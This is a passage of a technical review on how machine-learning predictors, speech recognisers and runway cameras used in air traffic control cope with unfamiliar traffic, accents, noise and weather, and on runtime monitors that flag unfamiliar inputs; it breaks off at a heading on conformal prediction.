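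There is little direct evidence of how the pandemic affected such models. datascience.aero's *Tips to re-train Machine Learning models using post-COVID-19 data* claims that almost every model trained on earlier data and dependent on human behaviour got noticeably worse, and it lists runway occupancy among the affected predictions, but this is a blog's general observation. Retraining is the obvious remedy, and *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) found that retrained models predicted delays better than models trained only once, provided that changes came often enough. However, retraining requires data from new landings, and the old model is still in use during the first of them. A model retrained on pandemic landings will also be out of date when passengers return, though its errors will be in the safer direction. If it expects the leader to fly at 121 knots and the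 leader flies at 133, the pair ends up 3.5 miles apart and the airport only loses capacity.

### A framework for rare and unseen landings

De Petris and colleagues designed their framework for this sort of problem, as part of European research under SESAR. They applied it to arrivals, departures and wake separation, using data from three major airports. EUROCONTROL's arrival models follow the framework, which starts with a model f that predicts the average behaviour. For arrivals, there is a separate model for each of a series of distances, which predicts the flying time from that distance to the runway threshold.

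A second model then adds a buffer b, which depends on the situation. The provider picks a tolerable error rate α, and the buffer should be just large enough that f(x) + b(x) falls below the true value y no more often than that. In the researchers' example, α is 2%, so the buffer should be large enough in 98% of cases. The researchers want the error rate to be roughly the same for all kinds of traffic, including rare ones.

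The coverage functions then check, on landings not used in training, whether the error rate stays below α for each aircraft type, airline, runway and so on. If the check fails for any of these, or there are too few landings to tell, a conservative rule with large buffers replaces the model. For arrival speeds, the rule uses the average for that aircraft type and wind or, if the type is too rare to have an average, the worst behaviour recorded in its wake category.

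This works well for thin coverage and for anything new that appears as an unfamiliar value in a field, such as a new aircraft type. It should also reduce the effect of a change in the traffic mix. If every kind of traffic has an error rate of 2%, the overall rate stays at 2% whatever the proportions.

It does much less to handle changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. The coverage functions describe past landings, so if an airline changes its approach procedure next month, the selector will still treat that airline as covered. De Petris and colleagues left live monitoring out of the framework. They also go too far in stating that the conservative rules guarantee safety in unseen cases, because the worst behaviour recorded in a wake category may not be the worst possible.

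Another weakness is that the selector checks each feature separately. The researchers point out that a frequent aircraft type with good predictions may lose its coverage because the same airline also flies a rare type with bad ones. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the selector can accept a combination on which the model often fails. Suppose an airline and an aircraft type each have 10,000 landings and share 100 of them. If the model fails on 30% of the shared landings and 1% of the rest, both the airline and the type have an error rate of about 1.3% and pass a limit of 2%, so the selector would use the model for the shared landings too.

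Checking every combination would fix this, but it takes about 150 landings without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate for one combination is below 2%. Thirty aircraft types, twenty airlines and five wind bands make 3,000 combinations, which would need 450,000 landings. A busy airport with 600 landings a day would take about two years to collect them if traffic were spread evenly over the combinations, and longer in practice because it never is.

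The evidence that the framework works is incomplete. De Petris and colleagues give target error rates rather than measured ones. They tested the departure and wake applications only on separate data from the local airport. For arrivals, they also tried artificial inputs and compared the results with a simple formula based on aircraft type and wind. The formula doesn't include weight either, so both could be wrong in the same way about an empty A320.

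### New procedures, closures, storms and emergencies

Some changes to airspace are deliberate. *FlowATC* (2026) presents a trajectory predictor that learned approach turns, holding patterns and descent profiles from recorded flights, without charts. At 28 points where traffic divides, its predictions match the proportions of aircraft that took each path, including the third that continued straight ahead. This is impressive, but the model has no input for a new chart. If an airport moved a turn by five miles, the model would presumably keep predicting the old turn until it had new tracks to learn from.

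London's control centre combines 32 basic sectors into 5 to 15 working groups, depending on demand, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). The grouping can change within a day, so a model trained on one grouping may have to handle another.

When a country closes its airspace, flights divert through neighbouring sectors on routes that rarely appear in the training data. The closure affects flow forecasts first. A tool that expects each flight to repeat its recent route will be wrong about all the diverted flights at once.

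A storm can change an aircraft's path without appearing in the model's input data. Pérez-Castán and colleagues could not include weather, so their detector cannot distinguish between two pairs of aircraft with the same positions, speeds and headings, even if one pair is about to turn around a thunderstorm. Including weather helps. *Handling Weather Uncertainty in Air Traffic Prediction through an Inverse Approach* (Lancia, Falanga and colleagues, 2025) combines storm maps and wind with traffic records to forecast reroutes up to 60 minutes ahead, and reports robust performance. But the controller's response is also uncertain. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) describes a case at Incheon, near Seoul, in which a controller turned an arriving aircraft off its usual path, making it unclear when the other aircraft would land and in what order. The researchers suspect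 that the controller was steering the aircraft out of cloud.

Emergencies are too rare and too varied for any airport's data to cover them. Keane and colleagues deliberately exclude them from the twin's traffic data, which is sensible for a simulator of normal operations. Pepper and colleagues say a full safety evaluation would include radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission, but they leave both to later work.

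### Tests on unseen sectors and airports

A few recent studies test a model somewhere new. The most detailed is a simulation by Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*. Their agents keep air taxis apart by telling them to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. The air taxis can hover, so the results don't apply directly to airliners.

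The agents trained on about 75 simulated days of traffic, with two routes crossing at a random angle in a sector 30 miles in radius. Aziz and Wei tested them on three layouts that were not in the training. They compared networks with one, two and three processing layers, and ran each layout 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of seconds per run that aircraft spent less than 5 nautical miles apart, added up over all pairs.

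| Airspace | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training layout: two crossing routes | 1,016 | 899 |
| Three routes that merge | 30 | 713 |
| Three routes that merge, then a crossing | 97 | 599 |
| Random routes with one turning point | 1,569 | 1,654 |

The three-layer network lost separation for slightly less time than the one-layer network on the training layout, but for more than twenty times as long where three routes merged. Choosing between them by their training results would therefore have favored the network that did much worse on the merging routes. Each figure averages three separately trained copies of the network, so one bad copy may account for part of the gap.

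The table also shows that an unseen layout is not necessarily harder. The one-layer network did far better on the merging routes than on its training layout, perhaps because every aircraft there had a preferred speed of 110 knots, while preferred speeds in training ranged from 60 to 120. The random routes were harder, and more so with more traffic. The one-layer network averaged 224 seconds of lost separation with up to three aircraft in the sector at once, and 3,626 seconds with seven or more. Aziz and Wei call the decline on random routes slight and attribute it to allowing only speed changes. Near collisions, within 500 feet, remained very rare, at 0.003 per run.

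*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), also about air taxis, reports that agents trained on one or five traffic scenarios did modestly worse on scenarios held back from training, and that the gap became negligible with ten or fifteen. The held-back scenarios came from the same generator and differed only in demand and departure times. The result therefore shows that the agents had not memorised particular flights, but it doesn't show that they could cope with a different kind of traffic.

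*FlowATC* tests a trajectory prediction model on longer horizons than it was trained on. When it could draw several possible futures, the model remained the most accurate of those compared up to 360 seconds ahead. Its uncertainty estimates also continued to roughly match its actual errors, while a rival generative model's estimates increasingly diverged from its actual errors. A provider that extended the rival model's horizon in a settings menu would get no warning that its uncertainty estimates had become less reliable.

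Moving a model to a new airport usually requires some data from that airport. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) pretrains a model at an airport with plenty of data and adapts it to Dublin with less. The model uses direction and ground speed instead of latitude and longitude, which keeps it from memorising the first airport's layout. The study had no runway labels for Dublin, so it uses one label for the whole airport, a serious limitation for predicting arrivals at a particular runway. *ASCENT* (2026) includes cross-dataset tests of a predictor for airports without control towers, where pilots arrange their own spacing.

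Tests with added noise are easier to run, but they measure only how models handle small disturbances to conflicts like those in the training data. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, trained models on the decisions of eight controllers and found them robust to 7.5% random noise in the inputs, with heading errors below 5.3 degrees. The thesis leaves wider generalisation to future research.

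### What simulated traffic adds

Collecting more data helps where coverage is thin, and simulation is good at producing crowded sectors and awkward crossings that real controllers would never allow to develop. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) uses a language model to turn a written request into a traffic scenario for a given sector. Project Bluebird uses the same approach to specify the number of aircraft, the routes and the conflicts to resolve. Keane and colleagues list sudden events such as storms as future work.

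Pepper and colleagues warn that agents trained in a simulator without randomness can learn its exact trajectories and may then do badly with real traffic. Their digital twin therefore draws varied climbs and descents from a model fitted to recorded flights. For the Boeing 737-800, the times at which simulated aircraft reach the bottom of their descent would have to shift by 32 seconds on average to match the recorded distribution, which is close enough to be useful for training. But because the variety comes from past flights, the simulator can't be relied on to produce behaviour that those flights lacked.

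The twin also cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and it changes an instruction to fly at 220 knots or more into an instruction to fly at exactly 220. Controllers often use holding patterns when a storm or a blocked runway stops arrivals, but an agent could train in the twin for years of simulated time without encountering one.

The shortcut used for Zurich, shifting real flights in time, creates a subtler problem. A recorded aircraft may have turned because a controller was keeping it away from another flight. If researchers shift its flight by half an hour, the detector learns from a turn that no longer has a reason.

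Models can also inherit the tendencies of a program that solves conflicts. In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) used rule-based solvers in two simulators to generate example solutions. Their agents receive a diagram that shows which headings and speeds avoid a conflict, but not altitude, and respond with a change of heading. More examples of this kind would still not include climbs, which are often the easiest way to resolve a conflict.

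Even a faithful simulator can have different inputs from live operation. For past traffic, the twin uses winds that a weather centre reconstructed afterwards from observations, but in live use it has to rely on forecasts. Keane and colleagues recognise that the effect of this difference needs checking, since a predictor tuned on the reconstructed winds would receive less accurate winds as soon as it entered service.

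### Physics-based predictors on unusual flights

A physics-based model could replace learned predictors that are unreliable on unfamiliar traffic, but it can be less accurate than a model fitted to local data. The standard physics-based model in Europe is EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which computes climbs and descents from thrust, drag and energy. Pepper and colleagues compared it with their own predictor, which keeps BADA's energy equations but adjusts thrust, drag and speed to fit local data. For Boeing 737-800s descending through London's airspace in one week of July 2019, BADA's average errors were 1,009 feet per minute in descent rate and 23 knots in airspeed, compared with 566 feet per minute and 17 knots for the adjusted model.

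An error of 1,009 feet per minute that lasts a minute uses up the whole vertical separation minimum, so relying on BADA isn't safe even for the most common aircraft type in the area. Pepper and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting descents mainly to airspace and airline procedures, which the laws of motion don't determine. The comparison favours the adjusted model, which had learned from the same airspace. It doesn't show which model would do better at an airport that neither had data from.

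BADA would also be wrong about an aircraft with a failed engine, because its equations would still use normal thrust. But an engineer who knew about the failure could reduce the thrust in the equations and get a reasonable estimate of the new climb rate. A predictor that learned only from tracks of healthy aircraft has no thrust setting to change. The adjusted model keeps the equations, and Keane and colleagues expect them to limit some of its errors on unfamiliar flights. The equations would keep the model from predicting a climb that needs more energy than the engines can supply, but it could still predict an ordinary descent for a pilot who is about to turn back.

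## Speech recognition and cameras outside their training conditions

Speech recognisers and cameras take in raw sound and images, so an accent, static or fog can change the entire input without pushing any single value out of range. Controllers still give pilots most instructions by voice, so software that followed the radio could warn a controller when a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly. Software that watched a runway could warn of a vehicle on it.

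### From a radio call to a checked readback

A recogniser first turns the audio into text. A parser, now often a language model, then picks out the callsign, the action and the value, for example BAW123, descend, flight level 240. Matching software looks for that callsign among the aircraft in the surveillance data, and a final program compares the instruction with the pilot's readback.

Software can correct some of the recogniser's mistakes by matching callsigns against the aircraft in the sector. If the transcript has BAW132 and the only similar callsign in the sector is BAW123, the software can correct it. But if both aircraft are in the sector, the instruction is attached to the wrong one with no visible sign of an error. A wrong level is harder to catch because nearly every multiple of ten is a level that some aircraft could fly. The software would also transcribe a false instruction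 from an intruder's transmitter as accurately as a real one.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a NASA survey in which miscommunication played a part in about 80% of aviation incidents and accidents. Its abstract gives a similar figure for faulty readbacks, a much narrower claim.

### One wrong digit in ten words

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. The instruction "Speedbird one two three descend flight level two four zero" has ten words. If the recogniser writes "two five zero", the word error rate is 10% and the level is wrong by 1,000 feet, which is the entire vertical separation minimum. If it gets every word right but adds "good morning", the rate is 20% even though the instruction is intact.

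The share of clearances transcribed without an error is also hard to work out from an average word error rate. If each word independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of ten-word clearances would be fully correct. Errors tend to cluster in bad transmissions, so the true share is probably higher.

The way a study writes numbers also affects the error rate. If "240" appears in place of "two four zero", it counts as one substitution and two deletions, which gives a perfect ten-word transcript a 30% error rate unless the researchers convert both to the same form. A difference like this may explain why two papers from the same Singapore air force laboratory give different error rates for WhisperATC, a version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser tuned on air traffic speech, on a set of real recordings called ATCO2. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes 16.7%, while *Adapting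 Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured rate of 38% for the largest WhisperATC model tested.

### Accents, airports and noise

Wee and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 37 hours of air traffic speech with Southeast Asian accents. They then tested it on more speech from the same source and on two other collections, ATCOSIM and ATCO2. ATCOSIM has about 10 hours of speech from simulated traffic, spoken with German, Swiss and French accents. ATCO2 has more than 5,000 hours of speech from ten airports, nearly all of it transcribed by machine. The table gives word error rates.

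| Recogniser | Southeast Asian accents | ATCOSIM | ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, untuned | 123% | 91% | 96% |
| Whisper small, tuned on ATCO2 | 70% | 54% | 43% |
| Whisper small, tuned on Southeast Asian accents | 10% | 51% | 57% |
| Whisper large, tuned on ATCO2 | 55% | 46% | 38% |

The third model gets about one word in ten wrong on the speech it was built for and more than one in two elsewhere. The collections differ in accent, place names, phrasing and recording equipment, and a provider that bought the model because of the 10% figure would face all of these differences at once. The untuned model's error rate can reach 123% because words the recogniser adds also count as errors. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words spoken, so the model must have added at least 23 words for every 100 spoken.

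Chew and colleagues report a similar result from a simulator for training controllers. Off-the-shelf recognisers had error rates of up to 107.8% on Singaporean-accented aviation speech, and tuning on mostly synthetic speech reduced the rate to 23.5%. If the software mishears a trainee's instruction, the trainee will see the simulated aircraft do the wrong thing and can repeat the instruction.

Vocabulary is harder for speech recognisers at airports without a control tower. Pilots there announce their own intentions, often in loose wording, and one aircraft may call itself N123AB, Cessna 23AB or simply Skyhawk. Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, found that recognisers trained on controllers and airline pilots did poorly on such calls. They got accurate transcripts by giving a general-purpose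 model the local runway names and a list of nearby aircraft from ADS-B. However, an aircraft missing from the list becomes harder to recognise, and the model may name a listed aircraft instead.

Noise is difficult to study because the noisiest recordings tend to be filtered out of the data. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) assembled 203 hours of real air traffic speech from ATCO2 in *ATCCaps*, with 170,385 utterances and 922 callsigns. For the training and validation data, they kept only clips that had a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, lasted at least one second and contained a callsign that matched a known aircraft. The matching relied on an earlier machine transcript, so it probably also removed clips whose callsigns had been transcribed incorrectly.

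Callsigns, flight levels and runway numbers consist largely of digits, and Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found such items especially easy to mishear. A recogniser's average error rate over all words therefore probably understates how often it gets them wrong.

Adding artificial radio noise during training is a common remedy, but Wee and colleagues got mixed results from it. Their best small model was trained with added noise, but their best larger model was not. They also warn that noise-removal software can make recognition worse.

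### Meaning lost from a correct transcript

A parser can make many errors even when the transcript is perfect. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham et al., 2026) tested eight language models on the text of 500 real utterances from the United States and Europe, in which five controllers had marked the actions and values by hand. The best model without extra help, GPT-5.4, recovered every action and detail in 44% of the utterances. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 61% when its prompt included rules and examples. The scoring was strict, since putting a heading in the wrong field counted as a failure just as omitting it did. The study also left out many current commercial models.

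The four models had persistent trouble with conditions attached to instructions. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words but allow the climb at different times. More than half of the utterances contained a condition. The models recovered 19% of these conditions on average without help, and between 54% and 59% with examples in the prompt.

Chang and colleagues also propose a score that falls close to zero when an instruction contains one serious error. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to lose each kind of information, and the researchers turned the ratings into weights. If the missing items carry a share q of the weight, an ordinary weighted score is 1 − q. The proposed score is a geometric mean that counts a missing item as 0.00001, so it equals about 10^(−5q). Writing flight level 250 instead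 of 240 gives a q of 0.32, an ordinary score of 0.68 and a new score of 0.02. Writing "Singapore tower" for "Singapore ground" is a less serious error, with scores of 0.92 and 0.39.

How steeply the score falls depends on that small constant. If the constant were 0.001, the wrong level would score about 0.11, but Chang and colleagues found that the main rankings of models stayed the same when they varied it. On 200 outputs, the new score correlated at 0.68 with controllers' ratings of acceptability, compared with 0.44 for a standard measure.

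The same study tested readback checking on 1,000 constructed readbacks, 700 of which contained an error. Before tuning, the model Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 71% of the readbacks as right or wrong, barely better than the 70% a program would score by calling every readback wrong. Tuning raised the figure to 94%, but the share of readbacks whose danger the model underrated also rose, from 3% to 8%. The untuned model had seldom underrated danger because it overrated the danger of nearly every readback.

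Most readbacks in live traffic are correct, so false alerts can outnumber real ones. If one in a hundred readbacks contained an error and a checker judged 94% of both kinds correctly, 10,000 readbacks would produce 94 real alerts and 594 false ones. Deng and colleagues address exchanges that fit none of the categories a checker has learned. SCOPE can label these as unknown instead of forcing them into a category, and it classified 91% of cases correctly. This test also used text instead of audio, and some of the text was synthetic.

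### Spoken procedures as formal rules

Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures*, built the whole chain from audio to a verdict. They write each procedure as a rule with a deadline, such as

G(instruction → F≤30 matching readback),

where G means "at every moment" and F≤30 means "at some point in the next 30 seconds". If a controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120 and no matching readback follows in time, the system reports a violation and shows the observations behind it. A further rule uses ADS-B to check that the aircraft then descends.

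For the test on real traffic, Luvini and colleagues took the busiest hour from each of three days in 2022 at Allegheny County Airport, near Pittsburgh. They marked 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks, using the audio and surveillance data without seeing the system's output. They then ran the system with different language models as the parser, keeping the rules and recordings the same. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). The counts are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

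| Parser | Violations found, out of 12 | False reports | F1 | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning before it answers | 7 | 2 | 0.67 | 38 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.3 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, reasoning before it answers | 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 3.9 s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.5 s |

The 0.85 in the abstract is for the parser that Luvini and colleagues recommend for reviewing recordings. For live use they prefer the faster Qwen2.5-7B, which missed a third of the violations. I would want to see the larger model tried live first, since 1.6 seconds is short compared with a 30-second deadline. The test also included only 12 violations, so finding 11 of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

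The system discards any call that it cannot interpret or match to an aircraft. If it discards a readback, it reports a violation that did not happen, which the controller can dismiss. If it discards the instruction, it has no rule to check the readback against, so a wrong readback raises no alert. Calls with heavy static or an unfamiliar accent are the most likely to be discarded.

Luvini and colleagues also altered real events to create 1,495 situations with known answers, and the rules gave the right answer every time. This is good evidence that the rules do what they were written to do, but it does not test the speech recognition. The two accidents they replayed from investigators' reports do not test it either. In the replay of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, the system reported 31 seconds before impact that an aircraft was descending against its collision-avoidance system's command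 to climb. In the replay of the 2006 Lexington accident, it flagged a take-off from the wrong runway 19 seconds before the crash.

### Words written over silence

A recogniser can also produce text when nobody has spoken. Word error rate cannot measure this because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero, so *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text as an error.

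Whisper's large-v3 model often writes text for audio that contains no speech, though the rate varies a lot with the test sounds. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports text for 40.3% of such inputs, while *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9%. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the rate was 61.9% for silent clips and 99.9% for real recordings without voices. Four of the other recognisers tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) wrote text for between 25% and 36% of files that contained only noise.

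Tuning helps, but it is easy to overdo. The best version in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* produced text for only 2.4% of silent clips, but for 47.8% of the voice-free recordings. Another model in the same comparison produced text for a fairly low 16.7% of silent clips, but deleted 58% of repeated speech. Such deletions would be dangerous on a control frequency, where a controller may repeat an urgent instruction such as an order to stop a take-off.

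There seems to be no published measurement of invented text on silent or noisy air traffic recordings. The error rates above 100% show that untuned Whisper adds many words to real air traffic audio, but it may add them while people are talking. To guard against invented text, Chew and colleagues cut out silence before transcription, using a detector that passes only audio it classifies as speech with high confidence. The detector could also remove a faint transmission.

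On general audio, Whisper often invents acknowledgements and phrases that belong in subtitles. A stray "thank you" on a control frequency does no harm, but a model tuned on air traffic speech might instead invent a "roger" or even a plausible readback, which a monitor could accept as the pilot's missing reply. This is a guess, but a provider could easily test it by running the recogniser on recordings of an empty frequency.

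### Vehicles in fog, glare and darkness

A pilot can read back an instruction correctly and still misunderstand it. Deng and colleagues mention the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, in which one crew mistook information about the departure sequence for permission to enter the runway. A readback checker cannot detect a misunderstanding when the readback is accurate, but a camera can still show an aircraft on the runway.

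Remote towers already have cameras, and detection software would mark aircraft, vehicles and debris in their images. Small objects cover few pixels, which gives the software little information. A 5-metre car at 2 kilometres covers an angle of about 0.14 degrees, so a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 40 degrees would show it about 7 pixels wide. A suitcase at the same distance would be about one pixel wide.

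Fog reduces an object's contrast with its background by a factor of roughly e^(−3d/V), where d is the distance and V the visibility. With a visibility of 2 kilometres, 22% of the contrast is left at 1 kilometre and 5% at 2 kilometres. An airliner may still cover enough pixels for the software to find it when a car does not. At night the camera may record little more than lights, so a vehicle with its lights off can be almost invisible. A low sun can turn part of the runway pure white in the image. Snow hides the markings, and a detector trained on summer video will have had no examples of the ploughs and sweepers that clear it.

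Dirt on the lens covers the same part of the view in every image. Software often compensates for a missed detection by checking several images in a row. If it missed a vehicle in 10% of images, and each miss were independent, it would miss the same vehicle in five images in a row only once in 100,000 cases. But a vehicle parked behind a smear stays hidden in all five, and fog also lasts much longer than five images.

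Public results for remote towers in each of these conditions are hard to find, and an overall average can hide poor detection in any one of them. In a hypothetical test with 9,800 vehicles in clear weather and 200 in fog, a detector that finds 99.5% of the first group and 60% of the second finds 98.7% overall. It misses 129 vehicles, 80 of them in fog. The controller can probably see a missed vehicle on the screen in clear weather but needs the software more in fog, when the controller and the software still depend on the same camera.

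### A search for hidden failures in an airborne detector

The best available experiment on such conditions tested an airborne system. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) looked for failures in AirTrack, which helps an aircraft detect and avoid other traffic. AirTrack takes two successive greyscale images and lists the objects it is tracking. The researchers described scenes by time of day (3 options), cloud (4), background (6), season (4) and weather (5), which gave 1,440 combinations.

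For each test, a language model chose a combination and an image generator drew the scene. Software then added a moving aircraft whose path came from real video, and AirTrack passed or failed. After every test, a statistical model updated its estimate of where failures were likely and how uncertain that estimate was. In a small, fixed share of tests, the language model's choice was replaced with one based on this estimate. The search found failures faster with these replacements than with random ones, and found many more than when the language model could consult the estimate but chose every test itself.

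Martin and colleagues first tried the method on coloured handwritten digits, using training data from which they had deliberately removed some examples. The search did well when they had removed a whole digit or a whole colour, and less well when they had removed ten random digit-colour pairs. A tower camera could have both kinds of failure. Fog affects every distant vehicle, so a search would soon find the pattern, but a failure limited to a yellow sweeper on wet concrete at sunset would be much harder to find.

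Martin and colleagues do not report miss rates for fog, snow or any other condition. Their search could not measure these rates directly because it concentrates on scenes where failures are predicted. Its list of conditions omits full night and dirty lenses, and 216 of the 1,440 combinations pair a clear sky with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm. Some failures may also come from generated images that no camera would produce. A tower operator could still use the method to decide which conditions to film first, then count the misses on real video.

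### What someone can notice afterwards

A controller who has just said "two four zero" and sees "250" in a label has a fair chance of noticing the error. The chance is smaller when the frequency is busy, and the controller has no chance if the transcript goes only to other software, as in the system of Luvini and colleagues. But at least two people heard the call, and either of them can ask for it to be repeated.

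When the system misses a vehicle, as when it misses a conflict, nothing on the screen prompts the controller to look again. The controller may not learn of the vehicle unless the driver calls on the radio or another sensor detects it. Surface radar is useful for this because fog barely affects it.

Speech recognition errors are also easier to measure from recordings than objects missed by cameras. A provider can have people transcribe a few hundred radio calls and get a reasonable estimate of how often the recogniser is wrong, since every call tests it. To find missed vehicles, someone has to watch hours of video of a mostly empty runway or compare the video with the radar record, and an object as small as a suitcase may not show up in either.

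## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

A provider can't list every unusual flight, accent or patch of fog in advance, but it can try to detect them as they occur. A runtime monitor is a separate check, during operation, on whether to trust a component's input or output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many published methods into three types. One type checks the operating conditions against the operational design domain, one compares the input with the training data, and one looks for signs of error in the model's own behaviour. The first two can reject a case before the model runs, but the third can do so only after the model has at least partly processed the input.

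### Checks on the operating conditions

The simplest monitor is a range check. It takes measurements such as altitude, speed and position, often from sensors that the model doesn't use, and accepts the case only if every measurement xᵢ is within its limits, aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ. Range checks are the easiest monitors to certify because engineers can read and verify each rule.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tried range checks on a drone that used a camera to detect people on a landing pad. The domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and a fenced-off part of an airfield. They made twelve flights, mostly over mannequins, and deliberately flew some too high, too low, too fast or with the camera tilted. On 587 hand-labelled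 images, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images taken inside the domain, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

The limits were clearly useful, but the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins inside them, and a range check can't catch those misses. It also can't check a condition that no sensor measures. The landing system that Dario and colleagues studied is meant only for clear daylight, but their data didn't record the weather, so their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

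Range checks also accept inputs that are inside the domain but missing from the training data, such as a business jet at 51,000 feet. Limits can depend on each other, for example by allowing a steep descent only at certain speeds. Such limits would catch some strange combinations, but someone has to think of each one and write a rule for it.

### Distance from the training data

The second type of monitor learns what is normal from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance D is a common way to measure how far a new input lies from that data:

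D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the input's properties and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. With only one property, D is the number of standard deviations the input is from the average.

Suppose a monitor checks each arriving aircraft's altitude and its distance from the runway. The two have a correlation of 0.9, because aircraft farther out are usually higher. An aircraft that is two standard deviations above average in both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 4.2. If the data follow a bell curve, about 12% of ordinary arrivals are at least this unusual. An aircraft that is equally high but two standard deviations closer than average has a D² of 80, which an ordinary arrival would almost never reach. A range check with limits at three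 standard deviations on each measurement would accept both aircraft.

The formula treats the training data as a single oval cloud. If half the arrivals come from the east and half from the west, the average position lies between the two streams, where there may be no traffic, yet the formula gives an aircraft there a distance of zero. It also ignores any property that isn't on its list. If weight isn't listed, the monitor classes a nearly empty A320 as normal, even though the aircraft will fly its approach 12 knots slower than usual.

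For images, the monitor needs a short list of properties to check instead of a million pixels. Torens and colleagues used brightness, saturation, the variety of grey levels and the amount of edges. On one flight they blurred the images by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The first three properties hardly changed, so a monitor using only those would have missed the blur. But the edge measure never rose above 0.01 on that flight, compared with at least 0.1 on the others.

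An autoencoder avoids the need to choose properties by hand. This network compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has been trained only on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂, usually as ‖x − x̂‖². *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a monitor built on a variant of the autoencoder, which ran in real time in a prototype for autonomous aircraft taxiing and flagged unusual images.

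An autoencoder may fail to reproduce a detail that is irrelevant to the task. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, simulated a car that used a camera to judge its distance from the car ahead. On an ordinary drive, the monitor's score rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign, because the autoencoder couldn't reproduce the sign. The score rose less when the monitor gave more weight to the parts of the image that affected the distance estimate.

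### Signs of error in the model's behaviour

The third type uses what the model computes, either its output or the values inside it. One example is the energy score. A classifier gives each class k a score sₖ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the energy is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. Suppose a model scores "conflict" at 10 and "no conflict" at 7 for one pair of aircraft, and at 3 and 0 for another. Softmax gives a 95.3% chance of conflict in both cases, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. The energies are −10.0 and −3.0, so a monitor that rejects energies above −5 would accept the first pair and reject the second.

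The energy score can fail on inputs very far from the training data. In the networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, class scores can grow without limit as the input is scaled up. If the top class score grows, the energy falls, which makes the input look more familiar. An altitude given in feet instead of metres could therefore look more familiar than a correct one. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several scores, including energy, in which none was best on every set of images and plain softmax confidence did best overall.

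Another approach is to train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. For M models with an average prediction f̄(x), the disagreement is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))².

If five models predict that an aircraft will land at 131, 132, 133, 134 and 135 knots, s is 1.4 knots. If they predict 118, 126, 133, 141 and 147 knots, the average is still 133 but s is 10.3 knots, and the monitor can reject the prediction. Running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one. The models can also make the same mistake, because five models trained on normally loaded aircraft would probably agree on 133 knots for the nearly empty A320. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses in live operation, but suitable for testing before deployment.

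Some monitors record the ranges of the model's internal values when its outputs were correct, and flag any input that produces values outside those ranges. Dario and colleagues also put monitors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to internal values in this group. Other monitors check whether successive outputs are consistent. This check could flag many of the encounters near Zurich in which the conflict classifier changed its answer, but it would not flag a wrong answer that stayed the same.

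A monitor that relies on the model's internal values may also fail when the model does. Image noise that distorts those values affects both the prediction and the check on it, which is a common-cause failure.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

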